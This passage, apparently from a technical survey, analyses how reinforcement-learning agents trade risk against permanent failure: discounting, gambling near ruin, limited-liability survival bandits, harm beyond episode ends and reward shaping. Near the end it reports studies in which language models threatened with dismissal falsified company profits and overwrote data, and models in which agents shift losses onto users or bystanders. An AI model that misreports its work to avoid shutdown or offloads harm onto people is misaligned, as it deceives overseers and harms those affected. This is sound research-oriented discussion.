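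Behaviour in a safe environment may not reveal which preferences an agent has. *On the Value of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) compares ordinary discounting with preferences that are averse to risk over the whole future. Both can explain the same economy when pollution does no harm. Once pollution raises the risk of a catastrophic collapse, the risk-averse preferences imply a much stricter policy.

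### Counting the same risk twice

A designer who sets γ to represent the chance of failure should not also model that failure as a state. Suppose the machine has a background hazard of 1% and there is no other reason to discount. Either γ = 0.99 or a 1% chance of entering the broken state represents this correctly. Using both counts the hazard twice, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 50. With g = 0.5, the agent then accepts a risk of 1.02% instead of 0.51%.

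The mistake is more serious if the risk depends on the action. In the original example, with g = 1 and p = 0.05, the agent chooses normal speed at γ = 0.99. If the designer lowers γ to 0.95 to account for this danger again, the expected loss from a fast step falls from 4.95 to 0.95. This is less than the gain of 1, so the agent switches to high speed. Failures that depend on the agent's choices belong in the transition probabilities, and γ should represent only reasons for discounting that the rest of the model leaves out.

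## How does the best policy change as the agent gets closer to failure?

The machine has only one working state, so its optimal speed stays the same until it breaks. Many agents instead have a margin of safety, such as money in the bank, that grows and shrinks over time. Chen uses a model of this kind, in which a risk-neutral agent keeps away from a catastrophe even though risking it would bring a better average gain. An agent that can expect to gain becomes cautious near failure, while one that can expect only losses may gamble there.

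### A model with a margin of safety

The agent's state is its wealth S, a whole number. At each step it chooses between a safe action, which changes its wealth by a fixed amount s, and a risky one, which adds W with probability p and otherwise subtracts L. From here on, p is the chance of winning, not the chance of a breakdown. The reward is the change in wealth, and it includes the whole loss L even if the agent had less than that left. If wealth falls to zero or below, the agent fails permanently and pays a penalty K. The Bellman equation is

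V(S) = max { s + γV(S+s) , p[W + γV(S+W)] + (1−p)[−L + γV(S−L)] }

with V = −K at zero and below. Chen solved 495 versions of this problem numerically, in two regimes:

- **Growth:** both actions gain on average, and the risky one gains more.
- **Decline:** both actions lose on average, and the risky one loses more.

Near failure, the optimal policy plays safe in growth and gambles in decline. An agent that considered only the immediate reward would always do the reverse.

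### Growth: playing safe near the floor

Chen's growth example from earlier has s = 1, W = 24, L = 30, p = 0.65, γ = 0.95 and K = 100. The optimal policy plays safe when wealth is 1 to 30 and gambles from 31 upwards.

The boundary lies at 30 because that is the size of a loss. An agent with 30 units would fail after one loss, while an agent with 31 would have 1 unit left and could recover by playing safe. An agent that follows this policy therefore never fails, but after a bad run it has to spend up to 30 steps earning 1 unit each instead of an average of 5.1.

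At a wealth of 31 or less, the agent needs d = 31 − S safe steps to reach 31, so its value is

V(S) = 20 + 0.95ᵈ · [V(31) − 20]

where 20 is the value of earning 1 unit at every step forever. Solving the example gives a V(31) of about 61. The table shows how much an extra unit of wealth is worth at different distances from failure.

| Wealth | Value at the start of the range | Value at the end | Average increase per unit of wealth |
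|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 29 | 35 | 0.6 |
| 11 to 21 | 35 | 44 | 1.0 |
| 21 to 31 | 44 | 61 | 1.6 |
| 31 to 61 | 61 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 61 to 91 | 80 | 90 | 0.3 |

Below a wealth of 31, the value curve is convex, so it gets steeper as wealth rises. Each extra unit of wealth brings the profitable gamble one step closer, and the amount by which the value exceeds 20 grows by about 5%, so each increase is larger than the last. Far above 31, the curve is concave apart from small ripples. Every extra 30 units let the agent absorb one more loss before it has to play safe, but the agent is less likely to need each further reserve, and would need it later. The value approaches 102, the value of gambling forever if there were no floor.

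A loss of 30 from anywhere in the safe zone takes the agent off the value curve and into failure, so the curve's convexity does not make gambling attractive there. Convexity normally favors gambling because, when both outcomes stay on the curve, a gain raises the value by more than an equal loss lowers it.

The penalty, K, is also necessary for this result. At a wealth of 7, playing safe until 31 is worth 31.9. Gambling once and then returning to the same policy is worth 42.7 − 0.3325K, so playing safe is optimal there only if K is at least a little over 32. Without the penalty, the loss of future reward would not make the agent play safe in all 30 states of this example, although Chen concludes that continuation values alone can produce cautious behaviour. Raising the penalty above 100 would change nothing, because the agent never incurs it.

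### Caution without a penalty

Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, shows that the best policy is cautious near failure in a model where bankruptcy has a value of zero. Wealth changes continuously, and at every moment the agent chooses the average growth and variance of its wealth. Each choice also gives an immediate payoff. No choice removes all the variance, so the agent can never rule out bankruptcy.

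Suppose the immediate payoff is the sum of two terms, one that falls as growth increases and one that rises with variance. Under some technical conditions, a poorer agent then takes less risk than a richer one, choosing higher growth and lower variance even though this reduces its immediate payoff.

Dutta's value curve is concave at every level of wealth, so the convex section in Chen's example is not a general feature of absorbing failure. The slope of Dutta's curve at wealth y is

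V′(y) = V′(0) · E[exp(−δT)]

where δ is the discount rate and T is the time at which an agent starting from y goes bankrupt under the optimal policy. To see why, compare two agents, one of which starts with slightly more wealth. The richer one can copy the poorer one's choices and receive the same payoffs until the poorer one goes bankrupt. At that point the richer one still has its extra wealth, which is all that its advantage is worth. The later bankruptcy comes, the more discounting reduces this advantage.

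Dutta chose continuous time so that wealth could not jump past zero. If it can, the modeller has to assign a value to each possible shortfall, and those values change the optimal policy near failure. Chen's model has such jumps and gives every shortfall the same penalty.

In one application of Dutta's model, the agent has a random income and chooses only how much to consume. As the agent becomes more patient and its discount rate approaches zero, its optimal consumption approaches zero at every level of wealth, because it saves everything it can to postpone bankruptcy.

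### Decline: gambling to delay failure

In Chen's main decline example, the safe action loses 16 units. The risky action has a 40% chance of winning 30 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The discount factor is again 0.95, but the penalty for failure is 100,000. The agent takes the safe action when its wealth is above 16 and the risky action when it is 16 or less.

At a wealth of 16 or less, the "safe" action leads to certain failure on the next step. The gamble fails with a probability of 60%, but a win usually gives the agent enough wealth for two more safe steps before it has to gamble again. Gambling therefore raises its expected survival from one step to about three. Every policy eventually fails, so the agent can only delay the penalty, and each step of delay reduces the penalty's weight by 5%. At a wealth of 10, the safe action is worth −95,016 and the gamble is worth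 about −87,000.

Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect, after the desperate long pass in American football. It appeared in the states nearest failure in all 69 decline configurations Chen tested.

In decline, the value curve looks like a staircase with a step every 16 units of wealth, because a safe action at any higher wealth lowers the agent's wealth by exactly 16 units. Each step rises 5% less than the one below it, so the overall shape is concave, with no convex section.

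This gambling also depends on the penalty. In decline, every future step has a negative average reward, so failure without a penalty would be a relief, as it is for an agent that loses 1 per step forever. At a wealth of 10, failing at once through the safe action is worth

−16 − 0.95K

Suppose the agent instead gambles once and, if it wins, plays safe until it fails three steps later. This is worth about

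−35.3 − 0.896K

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the gamble is better only if the failure penalty K is above about 357. With γ = 0.99, the threshold rises to about 1,770, because postponing a penalty is worth less to a more patient agent. If the penalty is 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.95 would gamble at this point, while one with γ = 0.99 would take less risk by choosing the safe action, even though that action makes it fail immediately.

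### Comparing a loss with a win

Chen also measures how much more a loss reduces the agent's future value than a win increases it. The measure, which Chen calls loss sensitivity, is

λ(S) = [V(S) − V(S−L)] / [V(S+W) − V(S)]

In growth, this ratio settles at a constant far from failure, and the constant has an exact formula. Far from the floor, the agent always gambles, because the risky action's higher average reward outweighs the small remaining effect of the floor. Without a floor, its value would be V∞, the average reward of the gamble divided by 1−γ. Let u(S) = V∞ − V(S) be the value that the agent loses because the floor exists. Substituting this into the Bellman equation cancels the rewards and leaves

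u(S) = γ[p·u(S+W) + (1−p)·u(S−L)]

Far from the floor, the solution shrinks by the same factor for every extra unit of wealth. Let z be the factor by which it shrinks over the length of one win, so that u(S+W) = z·u(S). If a loss is k times as large as a win, then u(S−L) = u(S)/zᵏ. Dividing the equation by u(S) gives

γ[pz + (1−p)/zᵏ] = 1

The left-hand side is a convex function of z. It is infinitely large as z approaches 0 and equals γ at z = 1, so exactly one z between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation. The ratio is then

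λ = (1/zᵏ − 1) / (1 − z)

In the growth example, k is 1.25, z is 0.60 and λ is 2.23. Doubling both losses and wins leaves λ unchanged, because only their relative size matters. Across Chen's 343 growth solutions, the formula had a median error of 0.14%.

If losses and wins are equally large, k is 1 and the ratio simplifies to

λ = 1/z, where γ[pz + (1−p)/z] = 1

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the formula gives a ratio of 1.55 for a win probability of 55%, 2.14 for 65% and 4.34 for 80%. At 50% the ratio is still 1.38, although Chen describes it as falling towards 1 as the win probability approaches 50%. It does so only if γ also approaches 1.

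The ratio λ therefore exceeds 1 even when the gamble is symmetric, and making losses larger than wins adds relatively little. In a comparison of 48 combinations of win probability, discount factor and loss size, most of the excess of λ over 1 was always present in the symmetric case. When losses were twice as large as wins, the asymmetry accounted for a median of 14% of this excess.

Chen compares these results with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 psychological account of choice under risk. According to the theory, people avoid risk when they stand to gain, seek it when they stand to lose, and give losses more weight than equal gains, by a factor that Kahneman and Tversky later estimated at about 2.25. The 2.23 in Chen's example is close to that figure, but other win probabilities, discount factors and loss sizes give quite different numbers.

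### Why the ratio falls as patience rises

For a symmetric gamble with a win probability of 65%, the ratio falls as the agent becomes more patient:

| Discount factor | z | Loss sensitivity, 1/z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.375 | 2.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.467 | 2.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.522 | 1.92 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 0.538 | 1.86 |

This is compatible with the finding that patience makes an agent more careful when failure would end a stream of positive rewards. λ is the ratio of two slopes of the value curve far from failure, so it doesn't measure how large either slope is. It also leaves out the immediate rewards, which affect the agent's choice too.

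For an impatient agent, the effect of the floor fades quickly with distance, so the value curve flattens quickly. The slope just below the agent's current wealth is then much steeper than the slope just above it, so their ratio, λ, is large even if both slopes are tiny. For a patient agent, the effect fades more gradually. Suppose the agent always takes a symmetric gamble of 1 unit and failure carries no penalty. At a wealth of 10, the floor lowers the agent's value by about 0.0001 at γ = 0.85 and by about 0.045 at γ = 0.99. The effect is 400 times as large for the patient agent, although its λ is smaller.

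The ratio is also a poor predictor of what the agent does. In the growth example with γ = 0.95, the floor lowers the value at a wealth of 301 by about 0.14, out of 102. A loss there reduces the continuation value by 0.12 and a win raises it by 0.06, which gives the ratio of roughly 2. These changes hardly affect the decision because the immediate rewards are −30 for a loss and +24 for a win, so the agent gambles.

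An agent's caution has to be judged from its policy, not from λ. At γ = 0.1, λ rises to about 29, yet the agent gambles at every level of wealth. Within 30 units of failure, the safe action is worth at most 1.57, while the gamble is worth more than 1.6 even after the expected penalty. At γ = 0.95, λ is only 2.23, but the agent plays safe in all 30 of these states. Chen likewise cautions that λ is a ratio of slopes and not a direct estimate of the psychological quantity.

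### Learning and noise

Chen also tested whether an agent could learn these value curves without knowing the probabilities. The agent used Q-learning with a table of separate estimates for each action at each level of wealth, up to 1,000. It trained for 500,000 episodes from random starting points and chose a random action half the time. Its learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in the growth example and 1.00 in the decline example. The learned policies also showed the safe zone in growth and the gambling near failure in decline.

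A high correlation means that the learned curve has nearly the same shape as the exact one, but the values may still differ. Chen calls the result a qualitative reproduction and recommends the formula when the probabilities are known. The agent could also start over as many times as it needed during training, which would be impossible if failure were truly permanent.

Another test added random noise to the agent's movements in a smaller growth example, with a safe gain of 1, a win of 8 and a loss of 10. The noise was symmetric, skewed or heavy-tailed, and the largest had a standard deviation of half the loss. When it affected only the safe action, λ changed by at most 0.41%. When it affected the risky action or both, λ fell by up to 9.6%. The pattern of safe and risky choices persisted at every noise level.

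These tests cover only problems with one dimension, two actions and a single floor. Chen left larger problems, continuous actions, incomplete observations and deep learning to future work. Chen shows that an absorbing failure state can produce patterns like those prospect theory describes, but does not claim that this is why people show these patterns, or that human loss aversion is optimal.

### Gambling to reach a goal

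In a related problem called red and black, after the bets in roulette, a gambler makes repeated even-money bets until reaching a target or losing everything. The gambler's only goal is to maximize the chance of reaching the target. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that if each bet is more likely to lose than to win, the best strategy is "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

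The opposite strategy, timid play, stakes 1 unit at a time. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives the probability that it succeeds from a fortune of x with a target of a:

[(q/p)ˣ − 1] / [(q/p)ᵃ − 1]

where p is the chance of winning a bet and q = 1 − p. With 50 units, a target of 100 and a 45% chance of winning each bet, timid play succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while bold play succeeds 45% of the time. If the chance of winning each bet is 55% instead, bold play succeeds 55% of the time and timid play almost always does. The ratio q/p is also the limit of Chen's z for a symmetric gamble as γ approaches 1.

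Pestien and Sudderth (1985), in *Continuous-Time Red and Black*, prove that when wealth moves continuously, the gambler should maximise the average gain divided by the variance. This rule explains the reversal. Doubling the stake doubles the average gain or loss but quadruples the variance, so it halves the ratio. Small stakes are therefore best when the ratio is positive, but large stakes are best when it is negative, because halving a negative ratio increases it.

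Bold play remains optimal in unfavourable games with even payouts when the gambler discounts the target. *Discounted and Rapid Subfair Red-and-Black* (Klugman, 1977) studies this case, in which reaching the target in n bets is worth γⁿ, and *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) notes the result in a review of earlier work. But in some unfavourable games with uneven payouts, bold play is not optimal at certain discount factors.

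A cap on stakes can also make bold play suboptimal. Schweinsberg proves that it does so for every win probability below 50% if the cap is an irrational fraction of the target. At some levels of wealth, the gambler does better by staking slightly less than the maximum, because a loss then leaves just enough to reach the target with fewer wins.

Bold play in red and black resembles the gambling in Chen's decline regime, but it aims to reach a target, while Chen's agent has no target and gambles to survive longer. Bold play usually ends the game quickly. From 50 units with a target of 100, the game ends after one bet, while timid play with a 45% chance of winning each bet lasts about 500 bets on average. A gambler who wanted to postpone ruin would therefore make small bets. Chen's agent can't do this near the floor, because its safe action loses a fixed 16 units.

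An agent that cares only about survival may also gamble near failure. Majumdar and Radner (1991), in *Linear Models of Economic Survival under Production Uncertainty*, show that an investor who maximises the chance of survival sometimes seeks risk below a critical level of wealth. In Dutta's model, by contrast, an agent that maximises its expected discounted survival time makes the same choice at every level of wealth.

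Biologists have proposed a similar switch for foraging animals. The "energy budget rule" predicts that an animal avoids risk when it finds enough food to maintain its weight and seeks risk when it does not. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) explains that a starving animal might survive another day on an unusually large find, while a smaller but reliable meal might not be enough. Many experiments have tested the rule, but according to *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, they offer only weak support for it.

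## What if the agent does not bear the whole loss?

In Chen's model, the reward includes every loss in full, even a loss larger than the agent's remaining wealth. Many decision-makers bear only part of the losses they cause. Under limited liability, for example, the shareholders of a bankrupt company lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's debts. An absorbing failure state can protect a reward-maximising agent in the same way, because it ends the agent's losses as well as its gains. The agent may then prefer an action whose average outcome is poor when all losses are counted, because somebody else bears the worst of them.

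### Losses that stop at the budget

Jarne Ornia and colleagues study this effect in an agent with a limited budget. Their model extends the survival bandit, which Filipo Perotto and colleagues described in 2019 and Charles Riou and colleagues later formalised. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with random payoffs. In a survival bandit, the payoffs also change the agent's budget, and the agent must stop when the budget is empty. If the budget is b and the payoff is R, the next budget is

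b′ = b + max(−b, R)

The budget cannot fall below zero, so the agent's reward is max(−b, R) instead of R. An agent with a budget of 10 that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10. Without discounting, the value of an action a with n rounds left is

Q(b, a) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) · V(b′)

where the sum runs over all budgets b′ above zero and V is the value with n − 1 rounds left. The first term favours risk, because it cuts off large losses. The second is the survival term, which makes the agent cautious.

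The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation when that budget reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
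| Moderate | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the extreme answer, which has the worst possible outcome. The cut-off halves the expected loss from a moderate answer, from 2 to 1, but reduces that from an extreme answer by 90%, from 5 to 0.5. In the last round, the assistant chooses the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

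### How budget and time affect the choice

With a large enough budget, the cut-off does not affect the agent's choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent chooses the action with the highest true average if its budget is at least the number of remaining rounds times the largest possible gain or loss. This bound can be higher than necessary. For the assistant's last round it is 100, although a budget of 50 is enough.

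With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent tries to survive. It chooses the action most likely to keep it going for another round if that action's advantage in survival probability is at least

(ε + V_max − V_min) / V_max

Here ε is the immediate reward the agent gives up by playing safe, and V_max and V_min are its highest and lowest future values across the possible budgets. If future value were the same at every budget, the expression would reduce to ε/V_max, the machine's break-even risk without discounting. V_max grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds left, while the difference between V_max and V_min usually grows more slowly. In a long enough task, even a small survival advantage therefore makes playing safe the better choice. An assistant with little satisfaction left and a long conversation ahead asks for more detail, gaining 1 per round, until it has enough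 satisfaction to risk a bolder answer. A second theorem gives a similar condition for the probability of surviving to the end.

With a small budget and few rounds left, the agent gambles because it has little future reward to lose and a bad outcome can take at most its small budget. It then ranks actions by their good outcomes alone, weighted by probability, which gives scores of 1, 9 and 9.5 for the three answers. The paper calls this "risk seeking" but notes that the term usually refers to the shape of a utility function, and the agent still maximises an expected total. This agent gambles even if a safe action has a higher true average, unlike the agent in Chen's decline regime, which gambles near failure because every action loses on average.

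### A game with two coins

In another of the paper's examples, a player starts with $1 and chooses one of two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its average payoff is zero if losses are counted in full. If the player runs out of money, the game ends and the player does not owe the rest of the loss.

In the last round, a player with b dollars ends with b + 1 after choosing silver. If b is at most 10, choosing gold leaves an average of (b + 10)/2, so gold is better when b is below 8. With $11 and two rounds left, choosing silver twice leads to $13. Choosing gold first leads to either $21 or $1. Silver then raises the $21 to $22, while another gold flip from $1 leaves $5.50 on average. The average of $22 and $5.50 is $13.75, so gold is the better first choice here too.

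In a three-round game, a player who starts with gold has a 50% chance of reaching this position and otherwise has nothing, so the expected final wealth is $6.875. Starting with silver leads to $2 with two rounds left, which is worth $6.50. Working backwards in the same way gives the results for longer games:

| Rounds in the game | Expected final wealth, gold first | Expected final wealth, silver first |
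|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $6.875 | $6.50 |
| 5 | $7.72 | $7.63 |
| 8 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $11.00 |

In games of nine or more rounds, silver is the better first choice, but a longer game can simply postpone the gamble. In a twelve-round game, for example, the best plan is to choose silver ten times, reaching $11 with two rounds left, and then switch to gold.

Suppose that someone else owns the money and has to pay any debt. In the three-round game, the player's best plan leaves this owner with an average of $1.25, while choosing silver throughout leaves $4. The player values the best plan at $6.875 only because the player does not count the average debt of $5.625.

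### Why a larger penalty changes nothing

Increasing a loss that already exceeds the agent's budget has no effect. If a designer tries to prevent the extreme answer by changing the reward for its bad outcome from −100 to −10,000, an assistant with a budget of 10 still loses only 10, so the extreme answer is still worth 9. Increasing the machine's failure penalty K does have an effect, because the agent bears it in full.

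Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding an alternative instead. They assume that the designer can adjust rewards based on the outcome and the budget, but not the action. The designer can then rule out a bad outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the action to be avoided. For example, asking for more detail always leads to a neutral outcome, which the extreme answer never produces. With one round left and a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 on the neutral outcome makes asking the best choice.

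This prevents the worst outcome but does not produce the best answer, which is the moderate one because it has the highest true average. The moderate and extreme answers share the same good outcome, and only the moderate answer can leave the user mildly dissatisfied. To make the moderate answer better than the extreme one at this budget, the designer would have to give that dissatisfaction a positive reward. The paper acknowledges that such adjustments can have unforeseen side effects.

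The agent and the person it works for may also care about different lengths of time. If the agent plans only a few rounds ahead, it gambles even when the consequences will affect the person for much longer. According to the paper, the number of extra rounds the agent needs to choose the safer action is roughly proportional to the value of its current position divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds.

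### Tests on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models. Three of them, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With three rounds and unlimited time to think, all three chose gold first. They chose silver when the game had ten rounds, and when they were told to answer quickly in the three-round game. The two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both games.

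The paper presents this as an illustration without statistical weight. The models' explanations are another reason for caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly capped losses at the budget in the three-round game but not in the ten-round game, where it valued the total gain from starting with gold at 4.5 instead of 9. It chose the right coin there without correctly weighing the longer future. The instructions also specified only that play stops when the money runs out, not that debts are cancelled. A model that assumed it had to pay the debt was right to choose silver in both games.

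Larger studies from 2026 show language models going bankrupt, but the causes look more like mismanagement than deliberate use of limited liability. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, five times each, starting with 100,000 yuan. A shop went bankrupt if its bank account was overdrawn for ten consecutive mornings. This happened in ten of the 90 runs, all from four models. Two of those runs failed on day 17, before any sales revenue had become available.

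The agents typically went bankrupt by buying stock that did not sell. Bank balances were negative on 177 mornings across 17 runs, and on 66 of those mornings the agent had enough money in a separate wallet to cover the shortfall but had not transferred it. The agents could not look up how many overdrawn mornings they had accumulated.

As in the theory, safer models tended to earn less. Three models kept more than 15,000 yuan in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners had the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. The agents showed no clear sign of gambling at the end of the year, when only final assets counted. Order cancellations clustered in the last two weeks, when agents had stopped shipping, but also in the first two, before they had started.

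Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested six models at poker, where players can lose only the chips in front of them. When the researchers cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100, most models entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The paper reports no uniform "last-stand" response. But the models saw only the current state of the game, not how many hands remained. The theory predicts opposite behaviour for long and short games, so these results neither confirm nor contradict it.

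The reward in Grady, Parker and colleagues' *KellyBench* (2026) treats ruin very differently. Models bet on a season of English football matches, and the reward after each matchday is

log(wealth after) − log(wealth before)

As wealth approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so ruin is infinitely bad. A player with this reward and $10 or less would never choose the gold coin, however few rounds remained. Yet several models went bankrupt in some of their runs, and every model lost money on average. Each model had to bet at least once per matchday, but it could have avoided ruin by keeping its bets tiny. Grady and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the models' failure to allow for errors in their own estimates. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% also made it hard to profit.

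*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested models on repeated gambles that lose on average. A small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once, and in 85% when it could change the stake every round. Its average stake was lower in the second case ($30.90 instead of $36.60), but it played about 16 rounds instead of two. The model lost its money through many moderate bets rather than bold play.

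The threat of termination can also lead a model to shift losses to other people. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models report a company's annual results and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. In two profitable years, every report was accurate. In the third loss-making year, three of the models reported a false profit in 80% of runs and the fourth did so in 40%. Some also overwrote the original data. In this scenario, the agent protects its own future at the expense of the company's board and investors. Each figure comes from only five runs per model, and the instructions suggested that the agent might not be fully monitored. The models also received no reward for staying in the job, so the experiment cannot show whether they were weighing future reward or imitating how people behave under such pressure.

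### Harm after the end of an episode

Most training takes place in episodes, and the return includes only the rewards up to the end of each episode. Harm that occurs later therefore doesn't affect the return at any discount factor, even γ = 1.

In the machine example, a fast step may crack the bearing, which stops the machine 50 steps later. The delay only reduces the weight of this loss in a continuing task, but a 100-step episode ends before a crack in its last 50 steps can affect the agent's return. The agent should therefore run at high speed throughout those steps, leaving the owner with a ruined machine, even if every fast step is certain to crack the bearing.

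Damage to others can have the same effect even without a delay. In the original 100-step task, the best plan is to run fast for the last 14 steps, which gains the agent 6.5 on average and carries a 51% risk of a breakdown. Suppose each breakdown also causes damage D to bystanders that the reward function does not include. The expected damage exceeds the agent's gain if D is above about 13, but the agent's best plan stays the same however large D is.

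If the time limit is only a truncation, the learning algorithm can add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. This estimate accounts for delayed harm only if the agent sometimes experiences that harm during training. If the harm always takes longer to appear than an episode lasts, the agent has no data from which to estimate it.

### How current language-model agents discount

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, which means no discounting, and that researchers rarely try other values. In the standard description, which *Hista and Numca* (2026) also uses, each word or word fragment the model writes is an action, and the only reward comes when the text ends. The return is finite without discounting because the text has a maximum length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that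 a lower γ would favour shorter answers.

Agents that use tools over many turns often have the same reward structure. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a single reward when the interaction ends. In *TreeHCA* (2026), this reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

With such a reward, failure takes away only the chance of success, not a stream of income. Suppose the agent expects to succeed with probability v, and a risky action causes permanent failure with probability p. The action is worthwhile only if surviving it raises the chance of success above v/(1−p). For p = 0.05, the chance must rise from 90% to at least 94.7%, or from 10% to at least 10.5%. An agent that is likely to fail anyway has little to lose, like the player with one dollar.

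A reward of 0 or 1 also limits the agent's liability. A wrong answer earns 0 even if the agent reached it by deleting somebody's files, unless the designer includes the damage in the reward. Code that passes its tests and fails a month later earns the full reward of 1.

If every episode has the same length, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove this in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, for agents that receive a reward of 1 at the end if they have met a goal, such as reaching a target without a collision. If the reward always arrives after H steps, the expected discounted return is

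γᴴ · P(success)

The factor γᴴ is the same for every policy, so all discount factors between 0 and 1 give the same ranking of policies. With this reward structure, making the agent more patient does not change how much risk it takes.

The size of the return still depends on γ. A reward of 1 received after 100 steps adds 0.37 to the return at γ = 0.99 but only 0.00003 at γ = 0.9. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) describes discounting as impractical for language models, partly because it shrinks the final reward that training is meant to increase.

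The ranking can change if episodes end at different times. If an episode ends at time T, the expected return is the average of γᵀ over all episodes, with failures counted as zero. Adalat and colleagues point out that this favours early success. Suppose a careful plan takes 30 turns and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hasty one takes 10 turns and succeeds 50% of the time. At γ = 0.95, the careful plan is worth 0.19 and the hasty one 0.30, so the agent chooses the hasty plan. At γ = 1, it chooses the careful one. To save ten turns, an agent would accept a relative reduction in its chance of success of up to about 40% at γ = 0.95, and about 10% at γ = 0.99.

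Setting γ = 1 removes this bias. If the designer wants some discounting, Adalat and colleagues show that the return is at most ξ below the probability of success when γ is at least (1−ξ)^(1/H), where H is now the maximum episode length. For episodes of up to 100 steps and an error of at most one percentage point, γ must be at least 0.9999.

Experiments with language-model agents show a similar preference for short episodes. *ProCredit* (2026) calls it a "length tax", because each additional turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for the final reward. When agents were trained with the paper's method at γ = 0.95, their interactions were 9% shorter than with a standard method for a smaller model and 20% shorter for a larger one. At γ = 1, the lengths were close to the standard method's. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 also improved task scores by about 3 to 13 points.

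## How large must a penalty for failure be?

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task, usually to guide a learning agent towards behaviour it would otherwise be slow to discover. A failure penalty can make a fully trained agent more careful because, unlike some forms of shaping, it can change which policy is best. In simple settings a designer can calculate how large the penalty must be, which depends strongly on the discount factor and on how long failure takes to occur.

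### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can easily distort a task. If a designer rewards a robot for every step towards a goal but does not charge it for steps away, the robot can collect reward forever by moving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

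F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. This addition never changes which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other change can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environments.

The proof is short. Over a run of T steps, the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so these terms cancel. The discounted sum of the additions is

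γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every policy starts in the same state s₀, so if the final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

For the machine at γ = 0.99, suppose the working state has a potential of 100 and the broken state has a potential of zero. A step at normal speed then yields 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. A fast step yields 1 if the machine survives and −98 if it breaks, which averages −3.95. This equals the earlier gain of 1 minus the earlier expected loss of 4.95. A breakdown gives a much lower immediate reward than before, but the working machine's continuation value has fallen from 100 to zero, so the total loss from a breakdown is the same. Shaping moves the loss from the future into the current step, where a learning algorithm can detect it sooner.

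Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several common algorithms, adding these rewards leads to the same updates as starting with value estimates based on the potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning in the same way as good initial estimates.

The final state needs a potential of zero because no later step can cancel a nonzero one. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second 10, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the ending worth 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

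A designer who adds a failure penalty breaks this rule on purpose. Suppose the broken state has a potential of −K and the working state has a potential of zero. Breaking the machine then adds −γK to the return, the same as a penalty of K on the next step. If the task continued and shaping also applied in the broken state, each later step would add a reward of (1−γ)K, and together these rewards would cancel the penalty completely. The penalty deters the agent only because the task ends before it can collect them.

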